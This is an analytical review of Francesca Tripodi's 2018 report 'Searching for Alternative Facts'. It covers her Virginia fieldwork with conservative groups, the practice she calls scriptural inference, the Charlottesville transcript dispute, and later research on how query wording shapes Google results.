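# Francesca Tripodi's "Searching for Alternative Facts" (2018)

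## The report and its fieldwork in Virginia

*Searching for Alternative Facts* is a study of how members of two Republican groups in Virginia decide which news to believe. The sociologist Francesca Tripodi wrote it during a fellowship at Data & Society, a non-profit research institute in New York, soon after finishing her doctorate at the University of Virginia. She later moved to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. The report came out in May 2018. MediaWell, a website of the Social Science Research Council, dates the report 18 May, and on 22 May Data & Society (2018) named it as one of two new reports that month.

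Both reports belonged to the institute's Media Manipulation Initiative, a programme on how people manipulate search engines, platforms and news outlets, and how they benefit from doing so. Tripodi's report focused on the audience, while the other, Whitney Phillips's *The Oxygen of Amplification*, dealt with journalists who risk spreading extremists' message by covering them.

That audience had caused much worry since November 2016. Many commentators held that "fake news" had won Donald Trump the presidency. *Dead Reckoning* (Caplan, Hanson and Donovan, 2018) separated two uses of the phrase, as an attack on the mainstream media and as a name for dubious content that imitates the look of news. A popular remedy was more media literacy, the ability to find, analyse and evaluate media messages. In *Alternative Facts, Alternative Truths*, an essay published three months before the report, Tripodi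 described the story behind that remedy, in which Russian bots had fooled Trump's voters, who would have chosen better if they had only checked the facts. She did not dispute the research showing that Trump supporters shared more junk news and visited more fake-news sites than other people did, but she objected to the picture of the voter that commentators drew from it. She wrote that this picture turned Trump's supporters into what the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had called "cultural dopes", people who absorb whatever their surroundings supply and act on it.

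Tripodi argues that the people she met were already doing what media literacy courses teach. They compared news stories with the speech, bill or document being reported on, a habit she calls scriptural inference and traces to Bible study. They then checked the news on Google, which they took to be neutral, although the wording of a search affects the results. Conservative media producers had learned to supply what such readers were looking for, and her main example is the video company PragerU.

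### Eight months with two groups

The study relies mainly on participant observation, in which a researcher joins a group's activities and records what happens. Tripodi first considered comparing a Democratic state, a Republican state and a swing state. She explained in an interview with the magazine FEED, *Dr Francesca Tripodi*, that she had only a year, so she chose Virginia, a swing state with a closely watched 2017 race for governor between the Republican Ed Gillespie and the Democrat Ralph Northam. From May 2017 to January 2018 she followed a college Republican group and a chapter of a national federation of Republican women's clubs. The groups met in different cities around the Blue Ridge Mountains, each with roughly 50,000 to 100,000 people. Arlie Hochschild and Katherine Cramer had recently studied the same voters in smaller places for two well-known ethnographies, Hochschild in Louisiana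 and Cramer in rural Wisconsin, and Tripodi deliberately looked for somewhat larger towns.

Both groups knew Tripodi was a researcher. She attended their meetings, fundraisers and barbecues, watched debates with them, joined a get-out-the-vote phone bank, and went to Bible studies and church services. She thinks being white, straight and a woman helped her gain access. She also went to events outside the two groups, including three rallies in Charlottesville: the torch-lit gathering that the white nationalist Richard Spencer organised in May, a Ku Klux Klan rally in July, and the "Unite the Right" rally of 12 August. She reports "hundreds of hours" of observation in all.

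She held interviews and focus groups with thirty people, fourteen men and sixteen women. Some belonged to the groups or had ties to them, and she met others at related events. Each interview took one to two hours. Afterwards, she connected with the interviewee on Facebook through an account she had opened for the project. The account let her see which stories people liked and shared, and what Facebook recommended to a profile whose contacts were mostly conservative. She also read, watched and listened to the media her interviewees had named, including *Fox and Friends*, *The Wall Street Journal*, Breitbart, Rush Limbaugh and PragerU.

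These thirty people were comfortable. All but one had a college degree or were working towards one, everybody aged 27 or over owned a home, and none of the students was the first in their family to attend university. They were also more involved in politics than most voters. Only one had voted for Trump in the primary. Ted Cruz was the favourite, followed by Marco Rubio. But most made phone calls and knocked on doors for Trump once he had the nomination.

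Tripodi analyzed this material using grounded theory, in which a researcher builds an explanation from the data instead of starting with a hypothesis to test. The researcher gives each passage in her notes and transcripts a short label, or code, compares passages that share one, and bases her explanation on the codes that recur. Tripodi followed a version of the method by the sociologist Kathy Charmaz. She coded for similarities and differences and marked the most striking "in vivo" codes, which are labels in the participants' own words. In a second, more focused round, she checked whether the themes she had identified held up. She then used the resulting categories to reread her field notes alongside the media her interviewees consumed.

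Tripodi's main idea came out of this fieldwork, with some help from a colleague. She told Nieman Lab in *From Bible study to Google* (2018) that the people she interviewed kept insisting on doing their own research, on going back to the exact wording, and on the difference between what Trump had said and what reporters attributed to him. The head of the Media Manipulation team said that this reminded her of Bible study. Tripodi then asked people whether they attended a Bible study, "and a bunch of them did", so she went to a few with a college student and a few led by a participant from the older group.

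Most of Tripodi's evidence for a link between Bible study and news reading is the same material that suggested the link to her. Finding an idea this way is legitimate, and grounded theory is designed for it. But she did not then test the idea on a new group of people, and she does not say how many of the thirty people she studied attended Bible study.

Tripodi also interviewed people outside the two groups. On 13 June 2017, the day of the primary for governor, she travelled through towns in the Blue Ridge and spoke with hundreds of voters as they left the polls, so that her questions could not sway their votes. When she asked where they went for news that they trusted, many laughed or shook their heads. When she asked how they had learned about the candidate they had just chosen, voters repeatedly answered, "I Googled it." Both parties held primaries that day, and Tripodi does not sort the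 voters by party. Their answers are therefore evidence of how Virginians in general look things up, but provide little evidence of what is distinctive about conservatives.

### What "conservative" means here

Tripodi takes the word "conservative" from the people she studied. She asked each interviewee, "How do you politically identify?", and reports that all of them answered "conservative", although she had met them through Republican organisations. In her interview with FEED, she said "most" rather than all. They were quick to add that plenty of Republicans are not conservative. One woman said the word was about morals and beliefs, and that parties came second. When asked what it stood for, people repeatedly mentioned faith, family, the Constitution and national security.

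Tripodi builds a three-part definition from this: a bond between Christian faith and patriotism, a particular view of the separation of church and state, and a wish to protect the nation.

Tripodi illustrates the bond between faith and patriotism with a ritual she calls "Prayer & Pledge". Every gathering opened with a Christian prayer. Just before the November election, a student named Silas (all names are pseudonyms) prayed that God would help Republicans into office so that they could serve his will. After the prayer, everyone stood, put their hands on their hearts and recited the Pledge of Allegiance. Tripodi recited it seventeen times in 2017. If the room had no flag, somebody would find one. A member once held up a phone showing an animated flag, and another time the whole group crowded around a restaurant window to see one in the distance. Members always said the words "under God",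 which were not in the original pledge, louder than the rest, and at one lunch two couples argued over whether a speaker may pause before them. After the pledge came the Virginia Republican Creed, which most people knew by heart. Its principles range from free enterprise and limited government to faith in God as essential to the nation's "moral fiber".

The second part of the definition concerns the wall between church and state, which Tripodi's interviewees believed keeps government out of religion, whereas schools usually teach that it keeps religion from controlling government. She points to Cruz and Mike Pence, then the vice president, as politicians who share the interviewees' view. In her account, this view explains an apparent contradiction in their wanting more regulation of abortion but less regulation of a baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They saw *Roe v.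 Wade*, the ruling that had made abortion a constitutional right, as godless law, and forcing the baker to make the cake as an intrusion on faith.

Tripodi makes a factual slip when she writes that her interviewees "vehemently disagreed with the Court's decision in both cases". The second case is *Masterpiece Cakeshop v. Colorado Civil Rights Commission*, which she dates to 2017. The Supreme Court heard arguments that December but did not decide the case until 4 June 2018, after her fieldwork had ended and the report had come out. It then ruled for the baker, the side her interviewees favoured. They most likely objected to the Colorado rulings against him, which the Court was still reviewing when she spoke with them. The error does not affect her contrast between abortion and the wedding cake, which rests on what people thought about the dispute and not on how the Court settled it.

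Tripodi and her interviewees describe the last part of the definition, protection of the nation, differently. The interviewees talked about defence, the police, the border and the rule of law. Tiffany, a student, said that military defence was really the only thing the government had to do for people. Tripodi describes the same commitment as a need to protect a Christian religious identity and a white racial identity.

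### The argument about race

Tripodi argues that whiteness is central to the conservatism she observed. The gatherings were almost entirely white. At a Gillespie rally, the crowd erupted and some people stood when he called for defending the border. He went on to pledge a ban on sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with federal immigration officers, and a crackdown on the gang MS-13. Tripodi thinks the gang's name, like the phrase "welfare queen", calls up a whole story about a group of people without the speaker having to tell it. She similarly interprets a remark by a retired pastor, whom she calls Pastor Tom, that immigrants should assimilate "into our culture" and not change it. She takes the culture he had in mind to be white as well as Christian.

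Tripodi says that the people she spoke to would "adamantly" deny that the acts she describes are racist, and that they rarely brought up race even when she asked about the removal of Confederate statues. Trish, a prominent member of the women's group, was tired of hearing that anyone white was a racist, and called that idea "fake news" too.

Tripodi does not find the silence about race surprising. She draws on the sociologist Joe Feagin, who holds that a "white racial frame" so pervades daily life that white people mostly cannot see it. This may well be right, but it makes her claim hard to test with her material. If both talking about race and avoiding it count as support for the theory, interviews can provide little evidence against it. Her case would be stronger if she had compared her subjects with, for example, a mostly Black or Latino congregation whose members held the same views on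 abortion, the Constitution and the border. Tripodi grants that people of colour might identify with the practices she describes, but she did not study any such group. Her observations show that the settings were white and that talk of protecting the nation often turned to immigrants. Her claim that whiteness holds the whole outlook together is an interpretation, and how convincing readers find it will depend a good deal on what they already think of Feagin's theory.

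### What the design can support

A study like this is good at showing that a practice exists and what it looks like up close, which is enough for part of Tripodi's purpose. A few dozen people describing at length how they check what they read is serious evidence against the claim that Trump's voters do not check it, whoever those people are and however she found them.

The fieldwork is much weaker evidence of how common the practice is. Tripodi did not select the thirty people at random. They were educated, well off and tended to join groups, and most had preferred another candidate to Trump. She also observed them in only one part of Virginia, during a single campaign. Yet she often writes "conservatives" when she means the people she observed, and she argues that her findings extend to politicians such as Cruz and Pence. She did no fieldwork with these politicians and bases that argument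 on their speeches and public positions.

She also had no liberal group to compare with the two Republican ones, as she acknowledges in the report and to Nieman Lab. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of what she saw comes from religion or conservatism, and how much is what educated people with a strong interest in politics do. A group of secular conservatives would also have helped answer this question.

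Tripodi did not record what people believed before and after they read a story or ran a search, so she did not measure the effects of either. Her fieldwork began six months after the presidential election. Her conclusion that these voters were not "tricked" into supporting Trump relies largely on their own later accounts of how they made up their minds, which could be wrong even if they were careful and sincere.

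The report also has some inconsistent details. Tripodi gives the age range of her interviewees as eighteen to seventy but quotes a retired banker in his late seventies, and she describes a Bible study as having thirty people in the report but forty in her February essay. These discrepancies don't affect the argument, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figures.

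## Scriptural inference, or checking the news against original texts

In scriptural inference, the reader finds the text behind a news story, reads it closely and checks the story against it. Tripodi took the name from Bible study, where people work through the words of scripture for themselves. In her February 2018 essay, she compares her interviewees to the Protestants of the Reformation, who did not want to depend on priests to interpret the Bible, and compares journalists to those priests.

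Andrew, who worked for a Republican member of Congress, gave the fullest description of the habit. When he knows an event is coming, he tries to watch it live. If he misses it, he reads a transcript "without any commentary" before any coverage. He then reads widely, from *The Wall Street Journal* and Fox News to *The New York Times*, the BBC and Al Jazeera. He concluded that "They all lie in one way or the other." Other interviewees were harsher about particular outlets. When a story differed from the speech, they took the difference as proof of bias and did their "own research", which for all of them began on Google.

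Tripodi watched a group practise something similar in a megachurch, where thirty people spent an hour on about twenty lines of the Bible. The pastor then turned to the new tax reform bill and urged them to read its text instead of trusting the mainstream coverage. He picked out a few lines, and the group discussed how the changes might help an employee of a large organisation but hurt a local farmer. He insisted that they also read the bill at home. The session partly supports the method, because a conservative group found a possible harm in a Republican bill. But a tax bill is poorly suited to this kind of reading. Much of it amends other laws, and its effect on a farmer may depend on provisions hundreds of pages apart, so the group would probably have learned more from a competent summary than from a few lines.

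### How it differs from literalism, originalism and source-checking

Biblical literalism is the belief that the Bible's words are true as they stand. Originalism is the legal theory that the Constitution means what it meant when the country adopted it. Scriptural inference is a habit that someone could have without holding either view. Tripodi tends to conflate the three, for instance when she says that Pastor Tom, who is retired, reads the Constitution much as Cruz and Pence do. In her essay she also calls the habit "arguably a postmodern method", which fits badly with the report's statement that everyone she observed believed in certain fundamental truths. Evangelicals more often talk of accepting a text at "face value". Patheos' *The full treatment* criticises that ideal for assuming that readers can identify a text's face value without adding anything of their own.

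Ordinary source-checking also starts with the original, but a historian who finds a letter then asks who wrote it, why, and whether its contents are true. Tripodi reports that her interviewees "put their trust in 'the original'". A transcript is excellent evidence of what a president said, but it is much weaker evidence that he was right.

Pastor Tom challenged Tripodi to find the separation of church and state in the Constitution, insisting that "The words are not there", and she confirms that they are not. He then used Thomas Jefferson's 1802 letter to the Danbury Baptists to explain the "wall of separation". In the letter, Jefferson quotes the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to establish a religion or to prohibit the free exercise of one, and says that it builds a wall between church and state. This partly supports Pastor Tom, because the amendment restrains the government and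 places no duty on churches. But the ban on establishing a religion also stops a religious majority from using the government to promote its faith, which he does not address. The absence of the phrase settles little either way, since the Constitution also lacks the words "checks and balances", yet several interviewees admired that principle and told Tripodi that the founders had taken it from Presbyterian church government.

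It is also unclear how literal these readers are. danah boyd, who founded Data & Society and helped Tripodi plan the project, describes the same fieldwork in *You think you want media literacy, do you?* (2018). boyd writes that evangelicals were not taking Trump's messages literally, and that for them "Metaphors and constructs matter more than the precision of words." Tripodi reports almost the reverse, that they rely on exact phrases. Her interviews contain both approaches, and a reader who can switch between them can defend a politician she likes against almost any criticism. Hannah, a lawyer, defended Trump by pointing to words he had not used, while the student Tiffany complained that reporters ignore "what he actually meant".

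*The faith filter* (2018), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, gives an example of the stricter standard. When Trump called members of the gang MS-13 "animals", Democrats took this as an attack on illegal immigrants in general. Republicans replied that he had named only the gang.

### What the Charlottesville transcript settles

Hannah's defence of Trump is the easiest case in the report to check in full. It concerns his response to the "Unite the Right" rally of 12 August 2017, where a white supremacist drove a car into a crowd and killed a counter-protester. Trump commented three times in four days. According to WPSU (2017), he first spoke of violence "on many sides", then, after criticism, condemned neo-Nazis, the Ku Klux Klan and white supremacists by name, and on 15 August told reporters that "there's blame on both sides". Hannah said that the mainstream media had been quick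 to accuse him of saying that there were fine white supremacists. "He never uttered those words," she told Tripodi, adding that this was why she could not take such outlets seriously.

The Los Angeles Times' *Read the complete transcript of President Trump's remarks at Trump Tower* (2017) confirms her account of Trump's words. Trump said the group protesting the removal of a statue of Robert E. Lee included "some very bad people", but that there were also "very fine people, on both sides". A few exchanges later he said he did not mean neo-Nazis or white nationalists, who "should be condemned totally". When a reporter asked whether he was saying the press had treated white nationalists unfairly, he answered, "No, no."

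Some of the coverage did get this wrong. In the *Atlantic* article *Trump Defends White-Nationalist Protesters*, Gray (2017) wrote that Trump had defended the white nationalists and said they included "some very fine people". Trump had excluded white nationalists from that description, and the quotation is also slightly inaccurate, since those four words do not appear together in the transcript. In the Snopes fact-check *No, Trump Did Not Call Neo-Nazis and White Supremacists 'Very Fine People'*, PerryCook (2024) rated the claim that he had done so false.

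But a transcript cannot show whether the people Trump described were there. He said that they had protested "very quietly" on "the night before" the rally. The Bulwark's *The "Charlottesville Hoax" Hoax*, an opinion piece by a writer who lives near Charlottesville and opposed removing the monuments, points out that the protest that night was a torch march at which people chanted "Jews will not replace us". Trump also said that the protesters had a permit. According to The Bulwark, the only permit that weekend was for the Saturday rally, which white nationalists had organised and at which Richard Spencer was the main speaker. The writer looked for a separate group of peaceful statue supporters and found no sign of one. Snopes later added an editors' note to PerryCook's article, saying that virtually every source describes a rally that white supremacists conceived, led and attended, and that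 Trump's characterisation was therefore wrong. This leaves Trump's claim about "many people" unsupported, though it does not prove that everyone there was a white nationalist.

The New Republic's *Why Is Snopes.com Helping Trump Clean Up "Very Fine People"?* goes further and objects to the rating itself, arguing that people who attend an event with swastikas and such chants are not very fine people, whatever they call themselves.

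Hannah was therefore right about Trump's words and that some journalists had misreported them. Whether he praised white supremacists depends on who was in the crowd. If nearly everyone on that side was a white nationalist, he praised some of them while describing them as something else. To work out who was there, a reader has to know what happened on the Friday night, and Trump's account of that night is misleading.

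### When there is no text to compare

Interviewees of all ages told Tripodi that the investigation into links between Russia and Trump's campaign was fake news. She explains that the students had no "original documents" to check the story against. Abraham said he had no reason to believe the press until someone produced "actual facts". Emily, who had edited her high-school newspaper, could see that there had been a conversation with the Russian ambassador but not where the collusion was. Henry, the retired banker, thought the people behind the story were trying to overthrow the government.

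Investigative reporting often depends on records and witnesses that readers cannot see, so anyone who believes only what she can read for herself will dismiss much of it. But by 2017 the public could read some documents about Russia and the 2016 election. In January, US intelligence agencies published an assessment that Russia had tried to help Trump win. In July, Donald Trump Jr. posted the emails in which an intermediary offered him damaging material on Hillary Clinton as part of the Russian government's support for his father. Trish, from the women's group, wondered whether Loretta Lynch, Barack Obama's attorney general, had set up the meeting that followed, and she cited a rumour about the Russian lawyer's CV. Trish does not mention the emails in the passage Tripodi quotes.

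Some of the doubts were reasonable. Special counsel Robert Mueller reported in 2019 that Russia had interfered in the election, but that his investigation had not established a conspiracy with the campaign. That fits Emily's caution much better than Henry's theory. Another student, Delilah, said people were not taking Russian interference seriously enough because of "the whole 'fake news' thing".

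### Testing the argument

Tripodi's case against the usual remedy for fake news has four steps:

1. These conservatives check the news against original texts.
2. They learned to do this in Bible study.
3. The habit deepens their distrust of the mainstream press.
4. Teaching more media literacy will therefore not cure "fake news".

Tripodi saw some of the checking herself. Her essay mentions the session on the tax bill and debate-watching parties that favoured channels without pundits, such as C-SPAN. But she relies mostly on what people told her they did. She concedes in footnote 35 of the report that they may not have gone back to the speeches or documents at all. She thinks their descriptions still matter because they show people looking for sources "on 'their side'" when they meet information that contradicts them.

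This concession weakens her argument more than she acknowledges. Someone who merely assumes that a transcript would vindicate Trump is showing loyalty, and hasn't learned anything about the press as they would by reading the transcript and finding a misquotation. Hannah may have watched the press conference, but her news alerts came from outlets including Breitbart, The Daily Wire and PragerU, so she could have picked up her argument from conservative media.

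The evidence that the habit comes from church is weaker. Tripodi writes that interviewees described "time and again" drawing on the kinds of skills taught in Bible study, but none of those she quotes makes the connection. Her strongest example is the pastor with the tax bill. Andrew credited his college professors, who had told him to get news from varied sources and reach his own conclusions. Tripodi told Nieman Lab that she was not claiming that all constitutional conservatives attend Bible study, only that returning to an authoritative text is a practice closely tied to Protestant evangelical churches. That may be historically true, but without a comparison group she cannot show that these readers got the habit from church.

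Distrust of the press could easily grow out of close reading, because anyone who compares a long speech with a short article will find omissions. The distrust could also come first, since people who trust reporters have little reason to look up transcripts. The interviewees often called news fake without comparing it with any text. Ezekiel's example was a CNN story that Trump had eaten two scoops of ice cream while everyone else had one, which Tripodi presents as a complaint about bias. Sam, a young man whose family sells Confederate memorabilia, admitted that much of the conspiracy site Infowars was "wacky" but credited it with naming its sources. Hannah excused Fox's bias by saying that the other channels were so hostile to Trump. Tripodi gives no example of anyone checking Trump's own claims against an independent record.

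Feelings may explain some of this better than reading habits do. In *Popular Religion and Participatory Culture Conversation (Round 5)*, a discussion between the media scholar Phillips and the religion scholar Bivins, Bivins does not discuss Tripodi, but he warns that terms like "faith" conceal "emotional multitudes". Trish told Tripodi that she kept political signs out of her yard because she did not want to put herself in danger. A person that frightened may distrust the press whether or not she has compared a news story with a speech. Phillips cites Tripodi among the researchers who argue that correcting a falsehood can entrench it. The Virginia fieldwork offers little support for that claim, because Tripodi did not correct anyone and measure the result.

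### The dispute over media literacy

Tripodi told CJR that conservatives "are actually extraordinarily media literate". This is true only if media literacy means just consulting many sources and questioning them. If it also includes judging sources well, Trish's rumour about the CV and Sam's patience with Infowars are poor examples of it.

boyd drew a broader conclusion from similar material. Wan (2018), in *danah boyd*, reported boyd's keynote at SXSW EDU, an education conference, in March 2018, which included the claim that many forms of critical thinking in American education "are backfiring right now". boyd argues that schools often teach a crude version of media literacy, in which students spot bias in a news story or learn to avoid Wikipedia and use Google. Students who already distrust the press come away with more reasons to think it is lying. The Russian broadcaster RT exploited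 the same attitude with its slogan "question more", under which one advertisement asked how reliable the evidence for human influence on the climate really was.

Postwar educators had the same worry. According to *You Are Here*, a book by Whitney Phillips and Ryan Milner, they did not want to present propaganda as a trick because students tended to become cynical about everything, including their teachers. Joho the Blog's *What's missing from media literacy?* (2021) put boyd's complaint as a matter of balance, saying that the usual lessons teach people how to disbelieve and that this is not enough.

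Several educators replied that boyd had criticised a distorted picture of media literacy teaching. Alexander, in *The powers of digital literacies*, praises Tripodi's work and accepts that a well-meant but ineffective lesson can do harm. But the college programmes he had seen mostly taught students to find sound sources and decide how far to trust them. boyd had asked critics for examples of programmes rooted in conservative and religious communities, and Alexander could not name one in the United States. However, Iaquinto and Keeler, of Regent University in Virginia Beach, trace the history and methods of Christian media literacy education in the country.

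As a more specific alternative to close reading, the educator Mike Caulfield teaches three moves for checking a claim online: look for previous work on it, go "upstream" to the source, and read "laterally", which means leaving the page to see what others say about it. Andrew goes upstream when he uses transcripts. In the Charlottesville case, going upstream leads to Trump's words, while reading laterally leads to the torch march. In *Yes, Digital Literacy. But Which One?* (2016), Caulfield also objects to treating digital literacy as a skill separate from knowledge of the subject. Hannah's argument illustrates his point, since she could not learn who had marched through close reading.

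Lateral reading works only for people who trust some outside sources more than others. Andrew already read a dozen outlets and thought they all lied. Someone like him may also doubt another newspaper's account of the march. Tripodi's fieldwork counts against lessons in general scepticism, but it does not test Caulfield's method, because she did not teach anyone his moves and then watch them read the news.

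## Google as a neutral fact-checker, and what later studies found

Tripodi's interviewees all began their "own research" on Google and treated its results as an independent check on the news. In her view, they overlooked how much their own search terms affected which results they saw.

Several of them trusted the ranking in particular. Phoebe, a journalist, read the first three to five articles because she assumed they were the most clicked or came from the most popular outlets. Sean, who had organised a student group for Trump at his previous college, said Google "works as a fact checker" and took the top results as a consensus. When Tripodi asked whether those results covered both sides, he had no comment. Silas, the student who led the prayers, said he tended to assume the first thing he saw was true and sometimes read only the box of facts Google displays about a person.

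Tripodi's interviewees had some understanding of Google. Silas remarked that it has a lot of influence, and Sean knew that it favours new and relevant pages. But a page can be new, relevant and popular without being accurate. Tripodi thinks that most people, whatever their politics, understand little about how Google ranks pages.

Two other interviewees described searches that would rarely change their minds. Sarah, a grandmother who runs her own business, sometimes found only what she had already read on Twitter. In Tripodi's view, she took the lack of other opinions in her results as a sign that there were none. Kayla, a student, would google any fact that might change her opinion and then look for people who said it was a distortion. Looking for a rebuttal is good practice, but she described doing it only for facts that contradicted her beliefs. A reader who does this will keep her opinions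 however well the search engine works.

### How a query can confirm a belief

Tripodi proposes that a person's beliefs influence the words she types into Google. Google looks for pages that match those words, and people who use the same phrase often share an opinion, so the results tend to support her view, which she takes as confirmation. Someone who practises scriptural inference is especially exposed because she searches for exact phrases from a speech or a news story. Tripodi's most extreme example is Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people in a Charleston church. By his own account, he had googled "black on white crime", and the first site he found was white supremacist.

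This differs from personalisation, in which a search engine uses data about people to show them different results for the same query. The writer Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" for what happens when algorithms show people mostly what fits their existing views. If personalisation caused Sarah's one-sided results, she could avoid them by using somebody else's computer, but if her wording caused them, she would get them on any computer until she changed her query.

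Tripodi blurs the distinction between the effects of a query's wording and of personalisation when she calls her finding an amplified filter bubble and adds that Google probably recommends pages based on past browsing. The evidence favours her point about wording. In *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018), Robertson, Jiang and colleagues collected results pages from the computers of 187 people after Trump's inauguration. They found little sign of a filter bubble, but the political lean of the results varied with the query.

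### The two demonstrations

On 25 January 2018 Tripodi tested two pairs of queries herself. One pair concerned the American football players who knelt during the national anthem. Trump had called for teams to fire them, and news outlets were debating whether the protests had driven viewers away. When she searched for "NFL ratings down", as someone checking Trump's side might, all the top headlines reported a decline, and Fox News linked it to the protests. "NFL ratings up" returned headlines about fans who still supported the league.

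The other pair came from the race for governor. The script at the phone bank she joined included the claim that Northam had approved $1.4 million of public money for a fake Chinese company. She asked the organiser for evidence she could send to doubters, and he told her they could "Google it!" Her search for "Northam fake Chinese company" brought up a local newspaper story, articles about who was behind the advertisement containing the claim, and a FactCheck.org page on what it left out. When she added "1.4million", a figure that both the advertisement and Gillespie had used, the results leaned Republican.

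Tripodi concedes in footnote 39 that this method is limited. Her own search history may have affected the results, and she could not tell what her interviewees would have seen. Two pairs of queries on one day also can't show how often wording matters, and she did not repeat the searches to see how much results vary when the wording stays the same. A neutral query, such as "NFL ratings 2017", would have been a useful control. She judged the slant of the results by eye, and she counted FactCheck.org's corrections as "more liberal information", which treats correcting a Republican advertisement as taking the liberal side.

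A more basic problem is that search results may agree with a claim because it is true. NFL ratings did fall in 2017, when the average regular-season game drew about 15 million viewers by Nielsen's figures, roughly 10% fewer than in 2016. Searchers therefore got the right answer from the query that favoured Trump and were misled by the one that challenged him. The protests were not necessarily to blame for the fall, since ratings had also dropped the year before and television audiences were shrinking in general.

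The Northam searches are better evidence, because a dollar figure is not an opinion and still changed the results. But "fake Chinese company" was also the attackers' language, and searching for it led straight to a fact-check, so searching for a campaign's own words evidently does not always return results that support the campaign.

### What partisans see and what they click

Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020), in *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections*, tested the effect of wording on a much larger scale. They asked people in California, Ohio and Texas which five searches they would use to learn about a Senate candidate. They kept the answers of 1,045 liberals and conservatives, which contained 1,878 unique queries. The day before the election, they ran the queries on Google from a browser with no search history to minimise personalisation.

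The two sides used different words but mostly got the same sources. Trielli and Diakopoulos measured overlap by dividing the number of shared items by the size of the smaller side's set. The overlap averaged 0.171 for queries and 0.448 for the pages that Google returned. They also counted how often each website appeared for each side. The average correlation between these counts was 0.985 out of a maximum of 1, and it was still 0.970 for queries that only one side had used.

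This is strong evidence against the idea that liberals and conservatives get entirely different information from Google, but it is a weak test of Tripodi's mechanism. The very high correlations are for websites, and one newspaper can publish both flattering and damaging articles about a candidate. More than half of the smaller side's pages did not appear in the other side's results. The queries were also bland. In Trielli and Diakopoulos' classification, more than half only named the candidate or the election, and only about 1% were about whether the candidate was good or bad. People also described searches they might make, which may differ from what they type when a news story has annoyed them.

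Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, recorded real searches instead. During the 2018 and 2020 elections, volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the results Google showed them. It saved results for 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020. The researchers also tracked which results people followed and which sites they visited overall. They scored news sites from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). The table shows the gap in these scores between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

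| News sources | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited overall | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in what Google showed people was about as large as the gap between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. Differences in people's queries and demographics largely explained it, so wording probably had a very small effect on average. People added more slant when they chose what to click, and more still in the rest of their browsing. The volunteers used desktop computers, and the scores don't capture differences between articles on the same site. An average over all searches could also hide a few queries with large effects.

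### Slanted queries and copied headlines

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied slanted queries directly, in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They asked people what they believed about topics such as caffeine, crime and nuclear energy, then what they would type into Google to learn more. On six set topics, between 9% and 34% of the queries leaned in any direction. Beliefs on these topics correlated only weakly with the direction of the query, between 0.13 and 0.24. The correlation was 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

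The queries that did lean one way could strongly affect what people believed. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of the phrase on all six topics, by between 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates and 1.39 for nuclear energy. In a follow-up on caffeine, participants all saw the same results but were told that these came from different queries, and their beliefs did not differ. The search results, rather than the suggestion in the phrase, had therefore changed people's minds.

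In the four studies with reported motives, only 5% to 11% of participants said they had searched to confirm what they believed. This supports Tripodi's view that people can search in good faith and still get a one-sided answer.

However, people's beliefs, acting through the queries they chose, affected their later beliefs much less than an assigned phrase did. In another caffeine study, 751 people searched with either their own query or a balanced one that Leung and Urminsky supplied. Beliefs before the search predicted beliefs after it with a coefficient of 0.64 for people using their own queries and 0.55 for those using the balanced one. The part of this link explained by the direction of people's own queries was only about 0.045, so people mostly kept their opinions for other reasons.

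These topics are also less partisan than the ones in Virginia, though Leung and Urminsky give one political example. Between the 2020 election and Joe Biden's inauguration, people in more Republican states were more likely to google "Trump won" or "Trump win" than "Biden won" or "Biden win". The correlation with a state's Republican vote share was 0.53. This shows that partisans' queries can differ a lot on a contested question, but it doesn't show what results they got or whether they believed them.

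Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran the experiments closest to what Tripodi's interviewees did, and published them in *Nature* as *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. In five experiments, they asked Americans to judge popular news articles with and without searching online. Searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles, by 5.7 to 10.7 percentage points. In one experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly judged an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false.

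In the last experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded what people typed into Google. When someone copied a false article's headline or web address, the top ten results included an unreliable source 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other queries. The original article accounted for part of the difference, but the figures without it were still 57% and 18%. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the queries that used this phrase, 63% returned an unreliable source, while none of those that mentioned famine without "engineered" did.

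This closely fits Tripodi's warning about exact phrases, but it suggests a different reason people use them. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to copy the headline or address. Those who shared an article's politics were slightly more likely to see unreliable sources, but that difference could be due to chance. Only about 9% of queries copied the headline or address. Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 15 points in the last experiment, so advising people never to search would have drawbacks too.

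Partisan search phrases do not always lead to partisan sources. In *Googling the Big Lie*, De León, Makhortykh and colleagues (2024) tested an idea from Tripodi's later work, that conservative leaders teach their followers insider phrases that return supportive material. In March 2021 they used automated browsers to search Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for news about fraud in the 2020 election. The phrase "stopthesteal" returned no articles supporting the conspiracy theory, although the researchers had expected phrases like it and "sharpie marker ballot arizona" to return more of them than broad queries did. The broad query "voter fraud 2020" returned the most on Bing and DuckDuckGo. The search engine mattered more than the query. Of the articles that discussed the theory, 3% supported it on Google and 12% on DuckDuckGo.

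These findings conflict less than they seem to. Writers of every political view use a candidate's name, so searching for it does little to filter results by viewpoint. Few people write "engineered famine", and most of them believe in it, so a search for the phrase mainly finds pages by believers until someone publishes a rebuttal containing the same words. By March 2021 journalists had spent four months rebutting the election claims by name. Searching for an exact phrase is therefore riskiest when the claim is new or obscure.

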